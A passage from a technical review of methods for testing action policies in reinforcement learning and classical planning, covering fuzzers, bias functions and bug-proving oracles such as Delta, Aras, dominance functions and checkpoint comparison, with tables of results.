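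The 553 states flagged in Highway may include some that are not bugs, so the totals don't show how often this happened. In Lunar Lander, 98 per cent of the seed-bugs also passed a comparison of failure probabilities, but that comparison used the same estimates from 50 runs.

### A Cart-Pole test in Gimitest

*Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source tool for testing reinforcement learning policies. The tool wraps the two functions that most simulators share, one that starts a new run and one that carries out an action. A tester can add code before and after each, for example to set the starting state or record the outcome. This makes π-fuzz easy to apply to a new environment.

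Gross and colleagues demonstrated their test on a policy for Cart-Pole. Their relaxation starts the pole closer to vertical. They found over 100 bugs, which are pairs of starting states where the policy kept the pole up from the larger angle but failed from the smaller one. They don't say how many pairs they tried, so we can't calculate a bug rate.

This relaxation also has an exception. If the pole leans left but is already swinging right, a larger lean gives the cart more time to react, so moving the pole closer to vertical makes the task harder. This affects the proof only if the supposedly easier state is unsolvable, because Cart-Pole is deterministic and any failure from a solvable state is therefore avoidable. A pole that starts almost upright and swings slowly can usually be saved.

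### Comparing expected rewards

A policy can also avoid failure but earn less reward than it could. *Using Action-Policy Testing in RL to Reduce the Number of Bugs* (Eniser, Lin and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to such cases. The fuzzer produces pairs of a state *s* and an easier state *s*′. The policy's expected reward from *s*′ should be at least as high as from *s*. If it is lower, *s*′ is a bug, by the same chain of inequalities as before, with expected reward as the value.

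The relaxation now has to guarantee that the best expected reward is at least as high in the easier state as in the original. A relaxation that works for failures may not guarantee this. Eniser and colleagues discount rewards, so a reward counts for less the later it comes. Lowering the ground in Lunar Lander may make a crash easier to avoid, but it also delays the reward for landing, which reduces its value.

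Nobody can compute the expected rewards exactly in these environments, so the oracle runs the policy *N* times from each state and pairs the *i*th run from one state with the *i*th run from the other. It flags *s*′ if the run from *s*′ has a lower reward in every pair. Eniser and colleagues used this rule in six environments, with 500 or 1,000 pairs of states in each, and added the flagged states to the policy's training. They leave the choice of *N* to the tester and don't report the value they used.

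The reliability of the rule depends on *q*, the probability that a run from *s*′ earns less than an independent run from *s*. The oracle flags *s*′ with probability

$$q^N.$$

Suppose first that the rewards from both states follow the same continuous distribution, so that ties almost never occur. The run from *s*′ then has a 1/2 chance of being worse in each pair of runs, so the probability of an unfounded flag is $1/2^N$. With five runs, this is 1/32, or about 31 in 1,000 pairs of states. With ten runs, it is about 1 in 1,000.

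The rule does much worse if a state occasionally yields a very high reward. Suppose the policy always earns 1 from *s*, while from *s*′ it earns 100 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. Its expected reward from *s*′ is 10, which is higher than from *s*, so the comparison gives no reason to suspect a bug. But with five runs, the probability that they all earn nothing and the oracle wrongly flags *s*′ is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent. It takes 29 runs to bring this below 5 per cent.

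Comparing the average rewards would not prevent this error, because five runs in a row can earn zero even when a reward of 100 is possible. If the run from *s*′ is worse in every pair, its average is also worse, so comparing averages would flag every state that the rule flags.

The rule's strictness has a drawback, because a single good run from *s*′ stops the oracle from flagging the state. Suppose the policy always earns 100 from *s*, but from *s*′ it earns 100 half the time and nothing otherwise. Losing half of its expected reward in the easier state is a serious bug. Yet each run from *s*′ has only a 1/2 chance of being worse than its paired run from *s*, so with five pairs the oracle flags the bug with probability 1/32, the same as for a state where the rewards from *s* and *s*′ follow the same distribution. More runs make the oracle even less likely to find this bug.

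### Training a rival on the policy's own runs

A rival policy that earns more reward from the same state can replace the relaxation. It is difficult to get a good rival without a second full training run, so *Learning from the Test* proposes training one on data that testers already have. The resulting system, Delta, works in two phases.

In the first phase, a fuzzer called CureFuzz spends two hours looking for starting conditions in which the tested policy fails. Delta records each step of every run, including the state, the action, the reward and the next state. It then trains a new policy, the challenger, by offline reinforcement learning, which uses only recorded data and requires no further runs. The researchers compared three methods:

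- Behavioural cloning (BC) copies the recorded actions.
- Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) estimates the future reward of actions, but chooses only among actions similar to the recorded ones.
- Conservative Q-learning (CQL) also estimates future rewards, and lowers its estimates for actions that are rare in the data.

A challenger can surpass the policy it learned from because the data contain good and bad runs through similar states. It can learn which action worked better and combine the good parts of different runs. A higher reward from one starting state is enough to prove a bug there, even if the challenger isn't better overall.

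In the second phase, Delta runs both policies from the same starting conditions and reports a bug if the challenger earns more reward, however small the difference. The main experiments use deterministic environments, so one run of each policy is enough, and the challenger's run proves that the higher reward was possible.

Delta finds new starting conditions by making small random changes to earlier ones. It favours conditions where the challenger was far ahead, where the tested policy reached unfamiliar states, or where the two policies took different paths. The first preference matters most for the total number of bugs found: without it, the count in one environment fell from 5,450 to 2,238.

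### The five environments

The researchers tested Delta on five simulated control problems, including Cart-Pole and Mountain Car. In Acrobot, the policy swings up a pendulum with two links. In Hopper, it moves a one-legged robot forward, and in Walker2D, a two-legged robot. Mountain Car and Acrobot give a reward of −1 for each step until the goal, so a total reward closer to zero is better.

They trained five challengers with each method in each environment, 75 in total, and ran the second phase for two hours with each challenger. In each cell of the table, the first number is the mean reward over 100 runs, and the number after the semicolon is the average number of bugs found.

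| Environment | Tested policy | BC | BCQ | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole | 495.7 | 497.1; 79 | 496.0; 106 | 499.8; 84 |
| Mountain Car | −129.8 | −129.0; 1,243 | −128.2; 3,752 | −126.6; 2,144 |
| Acrobot | −81.3 | −83.7; 2,900 | −84.2; 5,450 | −83.3; 4,811 |
| Hopper | 3,162.3 | 3,173.4; 1,232 | 3,204.4; 1,739 | 3,173.8; 875 |
| Walker2D | 3,925.5 | 3,961.3; 1,251 | 4,004.0; 1,543 | 3,996.5; 779 |

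The BCQ challengers found the most bugs in every environment, 2,518 on average. Training a challenger took much less time than training the tested policy, not counting the two hours of data collection. The researchers also gave the BCQ challengers to three fuzzers designed to find safety failures. Delta's own search found on average 50.2 per cent more bugs than the best fuzzer.

The totals include many similar bugs. In Mountain Car, the 3,752 bugs fell into 58 cells of the grid the researchers laid over the starting conditions. When they grouped the tested policy's runs by similarity, they found three or four patterns of behaviour. In Hopper, the 1,739 bugs were spread over 1,649 cells, though a coarser grid would have put them in fewer cells.

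### Why the highest reward did not mean the most bugs

In Cart-Pole, Mountain Car and Acrobot, the CQL challengers had the highest mean reward of the three groups, but the BCQ challengers found more bugs. *Learning from the Test* concludes that the qualities that bring the most reward are not necessarily those that expose the most bugs.

One likely reason is that the mean reward averages gains and losses, whereas the bug count includes only the states where the challenger wins and ignores by how much. Suppose one challenger beats the tested policy by 1 point from 90 of 100 starting states, another beats it by 50 points from 10 of them, and both tie with it in the rest. The second has the higher mean reward, with an average lead over the tested policy of 5 points compared with 0.9, but the first finds nine times as many bugs.

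A challenger can find bugs even if it is worse on average than the tested policy. In Acrobot, all three groups of challengers had a lower mean reward than the tested policy, and the BCQ challengers, which had the lowest, found the most bugs.

The differences in reward are also small, and the 95 per cent confidence intervals for BCQ and CQL overlap in all three environments, so another set of runs might rank them differently. The mean reward comes from ordinary starting states, whereas Delta steers the search towards states where its current challenger wins.

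### Noise, and what a losing challenger proves

In environments with random outcomes, Delta runs each policy five times from the same state and applies the Mann–Whitney test, which compares the ranks of the rewards. It reports a bug if the challenger's rewards are significantly higher at the 5 per cent level. In a version of Hopper with random gusts of wind, the BCQ challengers found 87.8 bugs on average, compared with 65.2 for CQL and 44.6 for BC.

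With five runs of each policy, the exact form of this test gives a false alarm in about 48 of 1,000 states where both policies have the same continuous distribution of rewards. These false alarms add up over a long search. Rare high rewards can also cause false alarms, because the test uses only the ranks of the rewards, not their sizes. If the tested policy earns 100 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, and the challenger always earns 1, the test with five runs each wrongly reports a bug with probability 0.59.

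*Learning from the Test* also argues that a challenger's failure to win is useful because it confirms that the tested policy is close to optimal. This doesn't follow, since the challenger learns from the tested policy's behaviour and may repeat its mistakes. For example, the runs of the ring policy that always steps up contain no step down, however many the tester records. A BC challenger would copy the upward steps, BCQ would stay close to them, and CQL would lower its estimates for any other action. All three would probably take five steps from cell 1, where one is enough, and Delta would find no bug. The paper's discussion of its limits is more cautious and treats the number of bugs found as a lower bound.

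## Generating test states by random walks

Steinmetz and colleagues built a fuzzer in 2022 that generates test states by random walks, and the later studies of policy testing in classical planning use versions of it. Every state the fuzzer generates is reachable from the task's initial state, so a policy could encounter it in practice if something disturbed its run.

### The 2022 fuzzer step by step

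The fuzzer works as follows:

1. Put the task's initial state in the pool.
2. Pick a random state from the pool and a random walk length from one to five.
3. List the actions that are possible in the current state, and drop those that lead to a state easily shown to be unsolvable.
4. Choose one of the remaining actions at random and apply it. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the walk has the chosen length.
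5. Add the last state of the walk to the pool.
6. Return to step 2, unless the pool has 200 states or five hours have passed.

Because a walk can start from any state in the pool, the pool gradually spreads further than five steps from the initial state. The time limit matters for small tasks such as the ring, where the pool can never hold more than six states.

In step 3, the fuzzer checks for unsolvable states by simplifying the task so that actions can make facts true but never false. If the goal can't be reached even in this simplified task, the state has no plan and can't be a bug. The check is fast but misses many unsolvable states, because they are solvable in the simplified task.

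Steinmetz and colleagues added two options to the fuzzer: a policy-quality bias that changes how it chooses actions in step 4, and a novelty filter that can reject states in step 5.

### The policy-quality bias

With the policy-quality bias, the fuzzer runs the policy from every neighbouring state before each step, then picks a neighbour with probability proportional to the length of the policy's run from it. The idea is that long runs are more likely to be sub-optimal.

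When the fuzzer tests the ring policy that always steps up, it can move the robot from cell 4 to cell 3, where the policy's run has three steps, or to cell 5, where it has one. It therefore chooses cell 3 with probability 3/4. From cell 3, it chooses cell 2 with probability 2/3, because the runs from cells 2 and 4 have four steps and two steps. A two-step walk from cell 4 thus ends in cell 2, which is a bug, with probability 1/2, compared with 1/4 without the bias.

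If the policy fails from a neighbouring state, the fuzzer immediately submits that state to the pool but gives it a weight of zero, so the walk never passes through it. Steinmetz and colleagues wanted to avoid pools full of adjacent bugs, which they considered less interesting than diverse ones. The option therefore both steers the walks towards long runs and collects failing states along the way, and the experiment didn't separate these two effects.

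The bias makes the walk slow. If a state has ten neighbours and the policy takes 100 steps from each, one step of the walk requires 1,000 decisions. An ASNet that needs 0.2 seconds per decision takes more than three minutes to make them.

### The novelty filter

The novelty filter admits a state only if it contains a fact, or a pair of facts, that no state in the pool contains. Suppose the ring also has a lamp, which is on or off, and a door, which is open or shut. The pool contains three states:

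- robot in cell 4, lamp on, door open
- robot in cell 4, lamp off, door shut
- robot in cell 3, lamp on, door shut

The filter rejects the state with the robot in cell 4, the lamp on and the door shut. This combination is new, but each of its three pairs of values already occurs in the pool. The filter would admit a state with the robot in cell 3 and the door open, because that pair is new.

Steinmetz and colleagues also considered stricter and looser filters. Requiring a new single fact was too strict in many domains, and checking combinations of three or more facts took too long.

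### Results on ten domains

The experiment covered ASNet policies in ten domains and used only tasks that the policy solved from the initial state. The researchers had perfect oracles for qualitative bugs, so the first column below gives the true share of these bugs in the pool. The second gives the share of solved states that at least one oracle proved to be quantitative bugs. The last column counts bug regions, which are connected groups of bug states, such as cells 1 and 2 on the ring.

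| Domain | Qualitative bugs, % of pool (bias off → on) | Quantitative bugs, % of solved states (bias off → on) | Regions of qualitative bugs per task (filter off → on) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 8.5 → 64.4 | 33.8 → 56.5 | 4.4 → 7.6 |
| MatchingBlocksworld | 5.9 → 1.1 | 53.5 → 60.0 | 0.7 → 0.5 |
| Floortile | 4.1 → 4.6 | 37.9 → 49.0 | 0.4 → 0.4 |
| Gripper | 0 → 0 | 87.1 → 90.2 | 0 → 0 |
| Satellite | 16.9 → 85.7 | 38.3 → 74.9 | 4.4 → 5.2 |
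| Scanalyzer | 4.0 → 28.5 | 13.8 → 16.3 | 3.3 → 5.8 |
| Spanner | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Storage | 21.0 → 44.5 | 17.1 → 23.4 | 1.1 → 7.1 |
| Transport | 17.7 → 50.9 | 46.7 → 48.8 | 1.1 → 5.7 |
| VisitAll | 79.9 → 86.9 | 28.8 → 23.1 | 6.3 → 9.5 |

The bias raised the share of qualitative bugs considerably in five domains, most of all in Blocksworld and Satellite. It helped little or not at all in MatchingBlocksworld, Floortile and Spanner, the three domains with dead ends, where the biased fuzzer mostly collected failures that no policy could have avoided. In Spanner, the policy failed from about 140 of the 143 states in an average pool, none of which was solvable. In MatchingBlocksworld, only about 1 per cent of the states where the policy failed were bugs.

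The figures for quantitative bugs are less reliable because some biased pools contained few solved states. For example, the drop in VisitAll is based on an average of about three solved states per task.

The novelty filter never changed the share of qualitative bugs by more than 7 percentage points, but it usually spread them over more regions. In Storage, the number of regions rose from 1.1 to 7.1 per task, while the share of bugs fell from 51.3 to 44.5 per cent. A tester who wants to find different weaknesses would probably prefer the filtered pool there, despite its lower share of bugs.

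Steinmetz and colleagues also ran the fuzzer and an oracle together for up to 48 hours on two Blocksworld tasks and two Scanalyzer tasks. The biased fuzzer took longer to find its first bugs but, given enough time, tended to find more than the unbiased one. Useful results took hours, though they expected less effort for policies that run faster than ASNets.

### Biases based on the shape of a run

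A run may be long only because the goal is far away. On the ring, the policy's run from cell 3 takes three steps, which is optimal, but the policy-quality bias still favors cell 3 over cell 5. *Action Policy Testing with Heuristic-Based Bias Functions* (Schuler, Eisenhut and colleagues, 2023) proposed biases that compare the policy's run with an estimate of how long it should be. Eisenhut and colleagues extended this work in 2024.

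Each bias function scores a state, and the fuzzer is biased towards neighbours with high scores. In the table, $s_0, \dots, s_n$ are the states on the policy's run, and $c(s_i,s_j)$ is the policy's cost of getting from $s_i$ to a later state $s_j$. The heuristic *h* estimates the lowest possible cost between two states, $h(s_i,s_j)$, or from a state to the goal, $h(s_i)$. The last three biases take the maximum over all pairs of states on the run with $i < j$.

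| Bias | Value of the state $s_0$ | Based on |
|---|---|---|
| Run cost | Cost of the policy's run | Policy |
| Goal distance | $h(s_0)$ | Heuristic |
| Detour | $\max\,[c(s_i,s_j) - h(s_i,s_j)]$ | Both |
| Surface | $\max\,[c(s_i,s_j) - (h(s_i) - h(s_j))]$ | Both |
| Loopiness | $\max\,[c(s_i,s_j) - h(s_j,s_i)]$ | Both |

The run-cost bias is the 2022 policy-quality bias with cost in place of length. Schuler and colleagues tested the first four biases and called the detour bias "loopiness", a name Eisenhut and colleagues later gave to the last function in the table.

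The detour bias looks for a stretch of the run that a shorter path could replace. From cell 1 of the ring, the policy takes five steps to reach cell 0, which is one step away, so the detour is 4. The surface bias checks whether the policy gets closer to the goal as it moves. The first two steps from cell 1 take the robot from distance 1 to distance 3, which gives 2 − (1 − 3) = 4.

The loopiness bias compares the current state with earlier states in the run. It is high if the actions taken since some earlier state have a high total cost but returning to that state would have a low one, as happens when a policy is about to complete a loop. In tasks without dead ends, a policy can fail only by looping. On the ring, the distance between two cells is the same in both directions, so loopiness equals the detour. From cell 3, where the policy is optimal, all three biases are zero.

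These calculations use exact distances, and Eisenhut and colleagues proved that a positive detour or surface value in a solvable state then shows that the state is a bug. If the run reaches the goal, the surface value equals the gap. But computing exact distances requires optimal planning, so the practical versions use the FF heuristic, which finds a plan for the simplified task where actions never make facts false. Its errors can make an optimal run look like a detour, so an oracle still has to confirm each bug.

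### How the comparisons worked

Both studies gave the fuzzer one hour to produce up to 100 states per task. To save time, they ran the policy for at most 50 steps from each neighbour and a total of 200 steps over all neighbours of a state. If the runs are long, the fuzzer therefore evaluates only about four neighbours.

The 2022 version of the fuzzer never walked through a state where the policy failed, whereas the new version always moves to such a state if it finds one among the neighbours. The new version also leaves out the novelty filter to make the results easier to interpret.

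The researchers then ran the best oracle from earlier work on each pool and compared the shares of states it flagged. For each task, they used the same number of states from every bias, so if one bias produced 90 states and another produced 50, they used only the first 50 of the 90.

This is fair to biases that produce few states, but does not show how long they take to produce them. In VisitAll in 2023, unbiased walks produced an average of 95.7 states per task, and the run-cost bias produced 29.2. The oracle flagged 84.0 per cent of the compared states from the unbiased walks and 90.4 per cent of those from the run-cost bias. If these shares held for the full pools, the unbiased walks would have found about 80 bugs per task in the hour of fuzzing, and the run-cost bias about 26.

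### Which biases won

In the 2023 comparison, either the detour or the surface bias had the highest flagged share in six of seven domains. The largest gain was in Blocksworld, where the detour bias reached 31.6 per cent, compared with 19.4 per cent for the run-cost bias. In Transport, the figures were 92.2 and 82.3 per cent. In Gripper, all biases were within one percentage point of each other. The goal-distance bias, which ignores the policy, was about as good as unbiased walks overall but clearly worse in Satellite, at 61.9 against 75.0 per cent.

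Eisenhut and colleagues tested ASNets in twelve domains and graph neural network policies in six. At least one of the detour, surface and loopiness biases beat both the run-cost bias and unbiased walks in eight of the twelve domains for ASNets and four of the six for graph neural network policies. The table shows the flagged shares for some of the domains, averaged over five runs.

| Policy and domain | Unbiased | Run cost | Detour | Surface | Loopiness |
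|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASNet, Beluga | 35.9 | 41.7 | 51.8 | 44.4 | 41.1 |
| ASNet, Woodworking | 55.6 | 78.2 | 81.1 | 88.5 | 75.9 |
| ASNet, Scanalyzer | 42.4 | 68.2 | 73.5 | 70.1 | 71.1 |
| ASNet, Floortile | 11.3 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| Graph network, Reward | 39.6 | 38.7 | 41.3 | 45.8 | 41.5 |
| Graph network, VisitAll | 41.3 | 59.4 | 51.9 | 51.1 | 58.6 |

In Beluga, a problem from Airbus's manufacturing, parts arrive by transport aircraft and have to reach the factory in the right order. Beluga and Woodworking are the only domains where a new bias beat the run-cost bias by about ten points and unbiased walks by more than that.

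Counting only the best of the three new biases overstates their benefit, because a tester has to choose one in advance. The detour bias is the safest choice on these figures. Its flagged share was higher than that of the run-cost bias in 14 of the 18 domains and lower in two, but the median gain was only 2.3 points.

Unbiased walks did best in Floortile, probably because of its dead ends. The fuzzer moves to failing states whenever it can, and many of those are unsolvable. In a separate comparison on smaller pools, the surface bias with exact distances, which by definition excludes unsolvable states, raised the flagged share from 3.9 to 31.4 per cent in Floortile and from 13.5 to 66.4 per cent in MatchingBlocksworld.

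Elsewhere, exact distances often helped little. In Woodworking, they reduced the surface bias's share from 83.6 to 66.3 per cent. Eisenhut and colleagues therefore doubted that further biases would help much. But such a comparison is limited, because it doesn't count bugs that a bias leads the fuzzer to if the oracle can't prove them.

### The fuzzing used in 2025 and 2026

The biases of 2022 to 2024 are now mostly of historical interest, because the two more recent studies in classical planning did not use them. In 2025, Eisenhut and colleagues returned to unbiased random walks because they wanted to compare policies on the same states, and biased walks would have produced a different pool for each policy. They generated the pools in advance, with up to 50 states for each task used to choose a policy and up to 100 for each task in the final test. Sievers and colleagues reused these pools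 in 2026, again with at most 100 states per task.

Biased fuzzing is still used to test safety when actions have random outcomes. *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning* (Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues, 2025) lets the policy choose every action and biases only the outcomes, towards states that seem close to violating the safety condition.

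## Proving that a state is a bug without optimal planning

A pool of test states is useful only if an oracle can identify which of them are bugs. By the theorem on bounds, the oracle must find something better than the policy's own run, such as a lower-cost plan. The 2022 oracles search for such a plan near the policy's run or the test state. In 2023, researchers began to reuse results about other states, and in 2026 they added runs of other policies from the same training.

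### Shortening the policy's plan with Aras

If a policy reaches the goal, its run is a plan, which Steinmetz and colleagues give to Aras, a tool that tries to lower the cost of any plan. If Aras succeeds, the state is a quantitative bug. *Action Elimination and Plan Neighborhood Graph Search* (Nakhost and Müller, 2010) describes the two methods that Aras combines.

Action elimination shortens a plan by removing unnecessary actions. It removes the first action, along with every later action that then becomes impossible, and checks whether the remaining actions still reach the goal. If they do, it keeps the shorter plan. Otherwise, it restores the removed actions and tries the next one. The method is fast, but it doesn't find every removable action.

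Plan neighbourhood graph search can also add new actions. It searches from every state on the plan, stopping each search after a fixed number of states. It then joins the results into one graph and extracts the lowest-cost path to the goal. If time remains, it doubles the limit and repeats from the improved plan. The new plan can combine steps from several searches, even if none of them found a shortcut by itself.

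On the ring, the policy that always steps up produces a five-step plan from cell 1. Action elimination can't shorten it, because removing any step makes all the later ones impossible. But a small search around cell 1 finds a one-step plan, which is to step down to cell 0.

Aras doesn't guarantee an optimal plan, so a state may still be a bug even if Aras finds no improvement. Nakhost and Müller found that Aras works best on tasks with loosely connected parts, such as transport tasks, where a change to one part of the plan rarely affects the others. It also needs a plan to start from, so it can't prove qualitative bugs.

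### Lookahead and undoable actions

The lookahead oracle tries every sequence of actions up to a fixed length, then runs the policy from each resulting state. If one of these combined plans has a lower cost than the policy's own plan, the test state is a quantitative bug. The oracle can also prove a qualitative bug, when the policy fails from the test state but reaches the goal from one of the resulting states. Steinmetz and colleagues limited the sequences to two actions. With ten possible actions at each step, this still requires about 100 runs of the policy for each test state.

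Two more oracles apply only if every action can be undone, as it can in seven of the ten domains in the 2022 study. All states in the pool are then solvable, so one oracle flags every state from which the policy fails. It requires no search and misses no qualitative bugs.

The other oracle goes back the way the fuzzer came. Suppose the fuzzer walked from an earlier state $s_0$ to the test state $s$, and each of its steps has an inverse of the same cost. One plan from $s$ is to reverse the walk and follow the policy from $s_0$. The state is a bug if

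$$V^\pi(s) > c(\text{walk}) + V^\pi(s_0).$$

For example, if the fuzzer walked from cell 5 through cell 0 to cell 1, going back to cell 5 costs 2 and the policy needs one more step from there. The total of 3 is less than the policy's cost of 5 from cell 1, which proves the bug. But if the fuzzer reached cell 1 from cell 4 through cells 3 and 2, going back to cell 4 costs 3 and the policy needs two more steps. The total is 5, so the oracle doesn't flag cell 1.

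The next table compares the flagged shares in per cent. It leaves out Spanner, where the oracles found no bugs. A dash means the oracle didn't apply or there were no states to test.

| Domain | Unsolved states: lookahead | Unsolved states: true share of bugs | Solved states: going back | Solved states: lookahead | Solved states: Aras |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 65.3 | 100 | 5.0 | 49.0 | 20.1 |
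| MatchingBlocksworld | 0.5 | 1.1 | – | 8.3 | 60.0 |
| Floortile | 0.7 | 4.6 | – | 33.7 | 49.0 |
| Gripper | – | – | 0.5 | 15.2 | 90.1 |
| Satellite | 88.2 | 100 | 1.0 | 70.5 | 37.4 |
| Scanalyzer | 40.7 | 100 | 0.1 | 12.3 | 7.9 |
| Storage | 88.5 | 100 | 0.4 | 13.9 | 23.4 |
| Transport | 97.8 | 100 | 1.5 | 37.1 | 48.6 |
| VisitAll | 19.8 | 100 | 2.9 | 12.2 | 15.4 |

Going back to an earlier state rarely helped. Aras flagged more solved states than lookahead did in six domains, most clearly in Gripper, but lookahead flagged far more in Blocksworld and Satellite. The oracles also found different bugs. In Blocksworld, all three together flagged 56.5 per cent of the solved states, compared with 49.0 per cent for lookahead alone. The figures for Floortile mean little because the policy solved only 1.5 states per task on average.

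Lookahead's recall for qualitative bugs ranged from 98 per cent in Transport to about 15 per cent in Floortile. Its recall for quantitative bugs is unknown because optimal planning was infeasible on most of these tasks.

### Dominance functions

All of these oracles evaluate each test state separately and discard most of the information they produce about it. Eniser and colleagues had already shown that a policy's run from one state can reveal a bug in another, but they wrote the rules for comparing states by hand. In *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing*, Eisenhut and colleagues automated the comparison with dominance functions.

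A dominance function *D* assigns a number to every pair of states, such that

$$D(s,t) \le V^*(s) - V^*(t)$$

for every solvable state *s* and every state *t*. It is therefore a lower bound on how much cheaper the task is from *t* than from *s*:

- If $D(s,t)$ is 2, the optimal cost from *t* is at least 2 lower than from *s*.
- If it is 0, *t* is at least as easy as *s*.
- If it is −2, *t* may be harder, but by no more than 2.
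- If it is −∞, the function gives no information about the pair.

Torralba introduced these functions in *From Qualitative to Quantitative Dominance Pruning for Optimal Planning* (2017) to help optimal planners discard unpromising states. His example is a truck that has to take packages from A to B, where every action costs 1. A package in the truck is one step closer to its goal than a package at A, because it no longer has to be loaded, so the function's value for this pair is 1. For the truck's position, the value is −1 in both directions, because the truck can drive from either place to the other in one action.

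The value for two complete states is the sum of the values for their parts. Suppose that in *s*, the truck and its only package are both at A, and in *t*, the truck is at B with the package on board. The sum is −1 + 1 = 0, which proves that *t* is at least as easy as *s*. The true difference is 2, because *s* requires three actions (load, drive, unload) and *t* requires only one, so the function underestimates the difference, as the definition allows.

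A program can compute such a function from the description of the task. It divides the variables into groups small enough to examine completely. For each pair of situations within a group, it starts with the difference between their distances to the goal, considering only that group. This value may be too high, so the program checks whether every action possible in the first situation has an adequate counterpart in the second, taking into account cost and side effects on other groups. If not, it lowers the value and checks again. The program does this once per task, and can then compare two states by adding up a few stored numbers.

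A dominance function turns the cost of one run into an upper bound for another state:

$$V^*(t) \le V^*(s) - D(s,t) \le V^\pi(s) - D(s,t).$$

If the policy's cost from *t* is higher than this bound, *t* is a bug. Suppose the policy has cost 10 from both *s* and *t*, and $D(s,t)$ is 2. Then *t* has a plan of cost 8 or less, so *t* is a bug. If $D(s,t)$ is −2 instead, *t* has a plan of cost 12 or less, so a policy with cost 13 from *t* is sub-optimal there. The relaxations of Eniser and colleagues correspond to $D(s,t) = 0$, so they would miss the first bug and couldn't compare the states in the second example.

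The state-morphing oracle is the simplest way to use this test. It changes one variable of the test state at a time, keeps up to ten of the resulting states for which the function gives a bound, and runs the policy from each. The changed states don't have to be reachable, because they are used only to obtain bounds. However, each comparison requires another run, which takes a lot of computation for ASNets.

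### Keeping an upper bound for every state

Bound-maintenance oracles avoid most of these extra runs. For every state *t* they encounter, they store an upper bound *u*(*t*) on the optimal cost. The bound is infinite at first. Once the policy has reached the goal from *t*, the bound is at most the cost of that run. The oracle then compares *t* with the states it has tested before and lowers the bounds in both directions where it can:

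$$u(t) \leftarrow \min\big(u(t),\, u(s) - D(s,t)\big), \qquad u(s) \leftarrow \min\big(u(s),\, u(t) - D(t,s)\big).$$

The oracle flags a state as soon as the state's bound falls below the policy's cost, so a later test can expose a bug in a state that the oracle had already checked without finding one.

Bounds also pass backwards along runs. If an action *a* leads from *t* to *t*′, then one plan from *t* is to take *a* and continue from *t*′ as cheaply as possible, so

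$$V^*(t) \le c(a) + u(t').$$

The oracle records the steps of every run of the tested policy, so when it finds a better bound for one state, it can lower the bounds of all the states before it. It also checks the intermediate states of each run, starting from the end, because if one of them is a bug, every earlier state on the run is a bug too.

Eisenhut and colleagues also added a short search, which visits 10, 100 or 1,000 states, giving priority to those that seem close to the goal. The search doesn't have to reach the goal, because if it reaches a state with a stored bound, it adds that bound to the cost of getting there.

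On the ring, an oracle that tries one step and then runs the policy flags cell 1 but misses cell 2, where the policy's cost is 4. After testing cell 1, the bound-maintenance oracle has stored the bound 1 for it, so the step down from cell 2 gives cell 2 the bound 1 + 1 = 2. This is below 4, so cell 2 is a bug with a gap of at least 2, and the oracle proves this by searching only one step ahead.

If the oracle tests cell 2 first, it can still flag the cell later. The robot can always step from cell 2 to cell 1, so $D(1,2)$ is −1. Once cell 1 has the bound 1, comparing the two cells gives cell 2 the bound 1 − (−1) = 2.

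The ring makes dominance functions look more powerful than they are. Its only variable is the robot's position, so computing the function means solving the whole task. In a realistic task, each group of variables covers only a small part of it, and for many pairs of states the function gives no bound.

A slower search can supply better bounds. Eisenhut and colleagues built a combined oracle that first tries bound maintenance and a search of 100 states. If this doesn't expose a bug, the oracle calls Aras for states that the policy solves. For states that it doesn't solve, the oracle calls enforced hill climbing, a planner that repeatedly searches for a state with a better heuristic estimate and continues from there. The oracle stores any improved bound and uses it for other states. Mehta and colleagues also search for any plan that reaches the goal, optimal or not, but only to decide whether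 a failed task was solvable.

### How well stored bounds worked

Eisenhut and colleagues tested the oracles on the ASNet policies from 2022 in nine domains, using test states from unbiased random walks. Each oracle had four hours per task. For a fair comparison, they counted only the states that all the compared oracles had processed. The table shows the share of states flagged in six of the domains. In the columns without Aras, the short search visited up to 1,000 states.

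| Domain | Optimal planner | Aras or hill climbing | Short search alone | Bounds, no search | Bounds and short search | Combined oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floortile | 3.2 | 4.9 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 5.0 |
| Gripper | 83.8 | 84.1 | 64.0 | 32.9 | 84.0 | 84.1 |
| MatchingBlocksworld | 9.6 | 8.8 | 2.9 | 0.0 | 4.6 | 9.6 |
| Satellite | 53.0 | 54.5 | 43.9 | 52.7 | 53.1 | 58.1 |
| Storage | 32.6 | 32.6 | 25.0 | 3.8 | 25.5 | 32.6 |
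| Transport | 34.4 | 35.3 | 20.1 | 27.5 | 29.3 | 35.4 |

An optimal planner proves every bug among the states it finishes analyzing. In four of these domains, it flagged fewer states than Aras and hill climbing, so it must have failed to finish analyzing some states within its limits.

Stored bounds made the short search more effective in all six domains. The benefit of combining the two methods was clearest in MatchingBlocksworld. Bounds alone exposed no bugs, and search alone exposed 2.9 per cent of the states as bugs. Together they exposed 4.6 per cent, so some of these bugs required both. The state-morphing oracle did worse, exposing only 11.0 per cent in Gripper, for example. It might do better with a faster policy, since it could then compare each test state with more than ten others.

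Bound maintenance also found bugs quickly. In Blocksworld, Scanalyzer and Transport, the search-based oracles that eventually found more bugs needed over half an hour to match its bug count. Its speed is useful to a developer who wants to see some bugs soon and can leave the slower search running.

The combined oracle missed about half of the known bugs in Blocksworld. It flagged 34.7 per cent of the states, while all the oracles together flagged 69.2 per cent. Simple lookahead did better, which suggests that the policy could often find a good plan from a neighbouring state even when Aras and the stored bounds found nothing. An oracle that runs more policies might therefore find the missed bugs.

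### What checkpoints can solve together

Training produces many versions of a policy, called checkpoints, and developers usually keep only one. Sievers and colleagues' policy comparison oracles compare the tested policy with the other checkpoints. If any checkpoint has a lower-cost run from a state than the tested policy does, the state is a bug. Delta's challenger works the same way, but it has to be trained specially for the test, whereas the checkpoints already exist.

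This only helps if the checkpoints differ in what they do well. To test whether they do, Sievers and colleagues took ASNet policies from a 2025 study by Eisenhut and colleagues, which included 240 checkpoints. They ranked the policies by their results on validation tasks, then compared the selected policy alone with portfolios that run several policies in turn and keep the best plan. The table shows how many tasks each solved from the initial state.

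| Domain | Tasks | One policy | Two policies | Five policies | Ten policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 60 | 51 | 55 | 56 | 56 |
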